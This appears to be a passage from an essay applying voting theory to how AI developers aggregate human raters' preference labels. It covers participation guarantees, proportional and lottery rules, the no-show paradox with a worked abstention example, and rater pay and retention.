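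That works only because no other rater shares her preferences. If 400 raters shared them, the floor would protect her even after she left, as long as one of the others stayed. The floor also leaves the majority worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a milder constraint based on public spirit, under which a person accepts a loss if it benefits the group enough. With nine raters against one, the outcome with the highest total welfare gives the nine 0.30 each and the tenth −0.50, an average of 0.22. The tenth would accept it over a coin flip only if she gave the group's average at least about 69% of the weight in her judgment and her own welfare the rest.

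Proportional rules address representation rather than individual influence, and they don't always need a lottery. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) finds that a fixed rule, which ranks options by a weighted sum of their features, can give people proportional shares over a long series of decisions. But people may not prefer proportional methods. In simulations for *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020), voters' average satisfaction was about 0.61 under a proportional lottery and 0.66 under majority methods, and risk-averse voters liked the proportional methods less. In majority comparisons of ten methods, the simulated voters would have chosen instant-runoff voting, which is subject to the no-show paradox.

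Developers could also show raters what their labels changed, if they could measure it. Wojtowicz and colleagues made two estimates of how each person's data affected everyone else's welfare, each from a different random half of the answers. For choices about kidneys, with about 480 comparisons per person and only five features, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90. For chatbot answers, with 57 comparisons per person, the correlation was only 0.39. A personal report based on so little data would be largely noise. A report for a whole group would be more reliable, but a rater who learns that 400 people raised b from 0% to 40% also learns that the other 399 could have done it without her.

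Meir discusses asking only a few voters, so that each has a real chance of changing the result. If a developer draws three raters from the pool for each prompt and takes a majority vote, a rater decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree, which happens 48% of the time. The less popular answer then wins about 35% of the time. Under random dictatorship with three raters, a supporter of b who is drawn raises the probability of her answer by 20 points on average. She works on only three prompts in 1,000, so her average influence over all prompts is still 0.06 points, but she does far less work for it. Meir worries that people who aren't asked stop thinking about the questions, which is a serious problem in a democracy but perhaps less serious in a labeling project.

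For most paid raters, being paid for all their time would probably do more to keep them than a participation guarantee. For the median worker in the American survey, three unpaid hours of waiting a week would cost about $1.40 per hour worked, more than 20 times the six cents estimated above for the value of influence. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that groups' shares can become more unequal over time if a fairness rule equalizes something other than what makes people leave, so developers need to find out what that is. Giving every ballot equal weight won't keep a pool balanced if one group gets fewer tasks or waits longer without pay.

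### When an honest ballot backfires

The best argument for the participation axiom is that, without it, an honest label can hurt the rater who gives it. Under random dictatorship, a rater in the 600-to-400 example raises the probability of her favourite by only 0.06 percentage points by voting. But in the earlier example with missing comparisons, one honest label lowered the probability of a rater's favourite by 50 points. If she had known, she would have skipped the task, which she could do without quitting.

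Groups can also gain by abstaining together. Suppose 100 raters compare a blunt, a balanced and a gentle answer, and a rule repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places:

| Number of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 35 | blunt, balanced, gentle |
| 5 | balanced, blunt, gentle |
| 20 | balanced, gentle, blunt |
| 40 | gentle, balanced, blunt |

The balanced answer has only 25 first places, so the rule eliminates it, and the gentle answer beats the blunt one by 60 to 40. If 11 of the raters who rank the blunt answer first stay away, that answer has only 24 first places and is eliminated instead. The balanced answer then beats the gentle one by 49 to 40, so the 11 raters get their second choice instead of their last by staying away.

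In *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, Mohsin (2026) finds that groups of voters can often get a better winner by abstaining when the options lie along a single line, such as from blunt to gentle. In some simulations with nine options, a group could gain this way in about 95% of elections. Voters could have reason to abstain without seeing each other's ballots, if they knew the order of the options and roughly how opinion was distributed. In one case with five options, three voters preferred the second option on the line, then the first, third, fourth and fifth. When they abstained, they got a better winner in 14.1% of elections, a worse one in 1.2% and the same one in the rest.

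Standard reward modelling doesn't eliminate responses this way, but majority labels and missing comparisons can also leave a rater with a worse result than if they had not voted. Raters in a union or workers' association could share what they know and agree on which tasks to skip.

A rule that violates the axiom may still be safe on a particular question. Mohsin proves that when voters' preferences fit along a single line, no group can gain by abstaining under a rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. Suppose a wins and a group that prefers b to a leaves. a's lead over b then grows. On a single line some option is always undefeated, and the rule elects such an option, so b can't win because it still loses to a. This guarantee doesn't extend to questions that involve several conflicting considerations, such as accuracy, tone and safety.

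Most raters today know too little about the outcome to exploit such a rule. That would change if developers showed them the effect of their labels, because they could then see when an honest label made the outcome worse for them.
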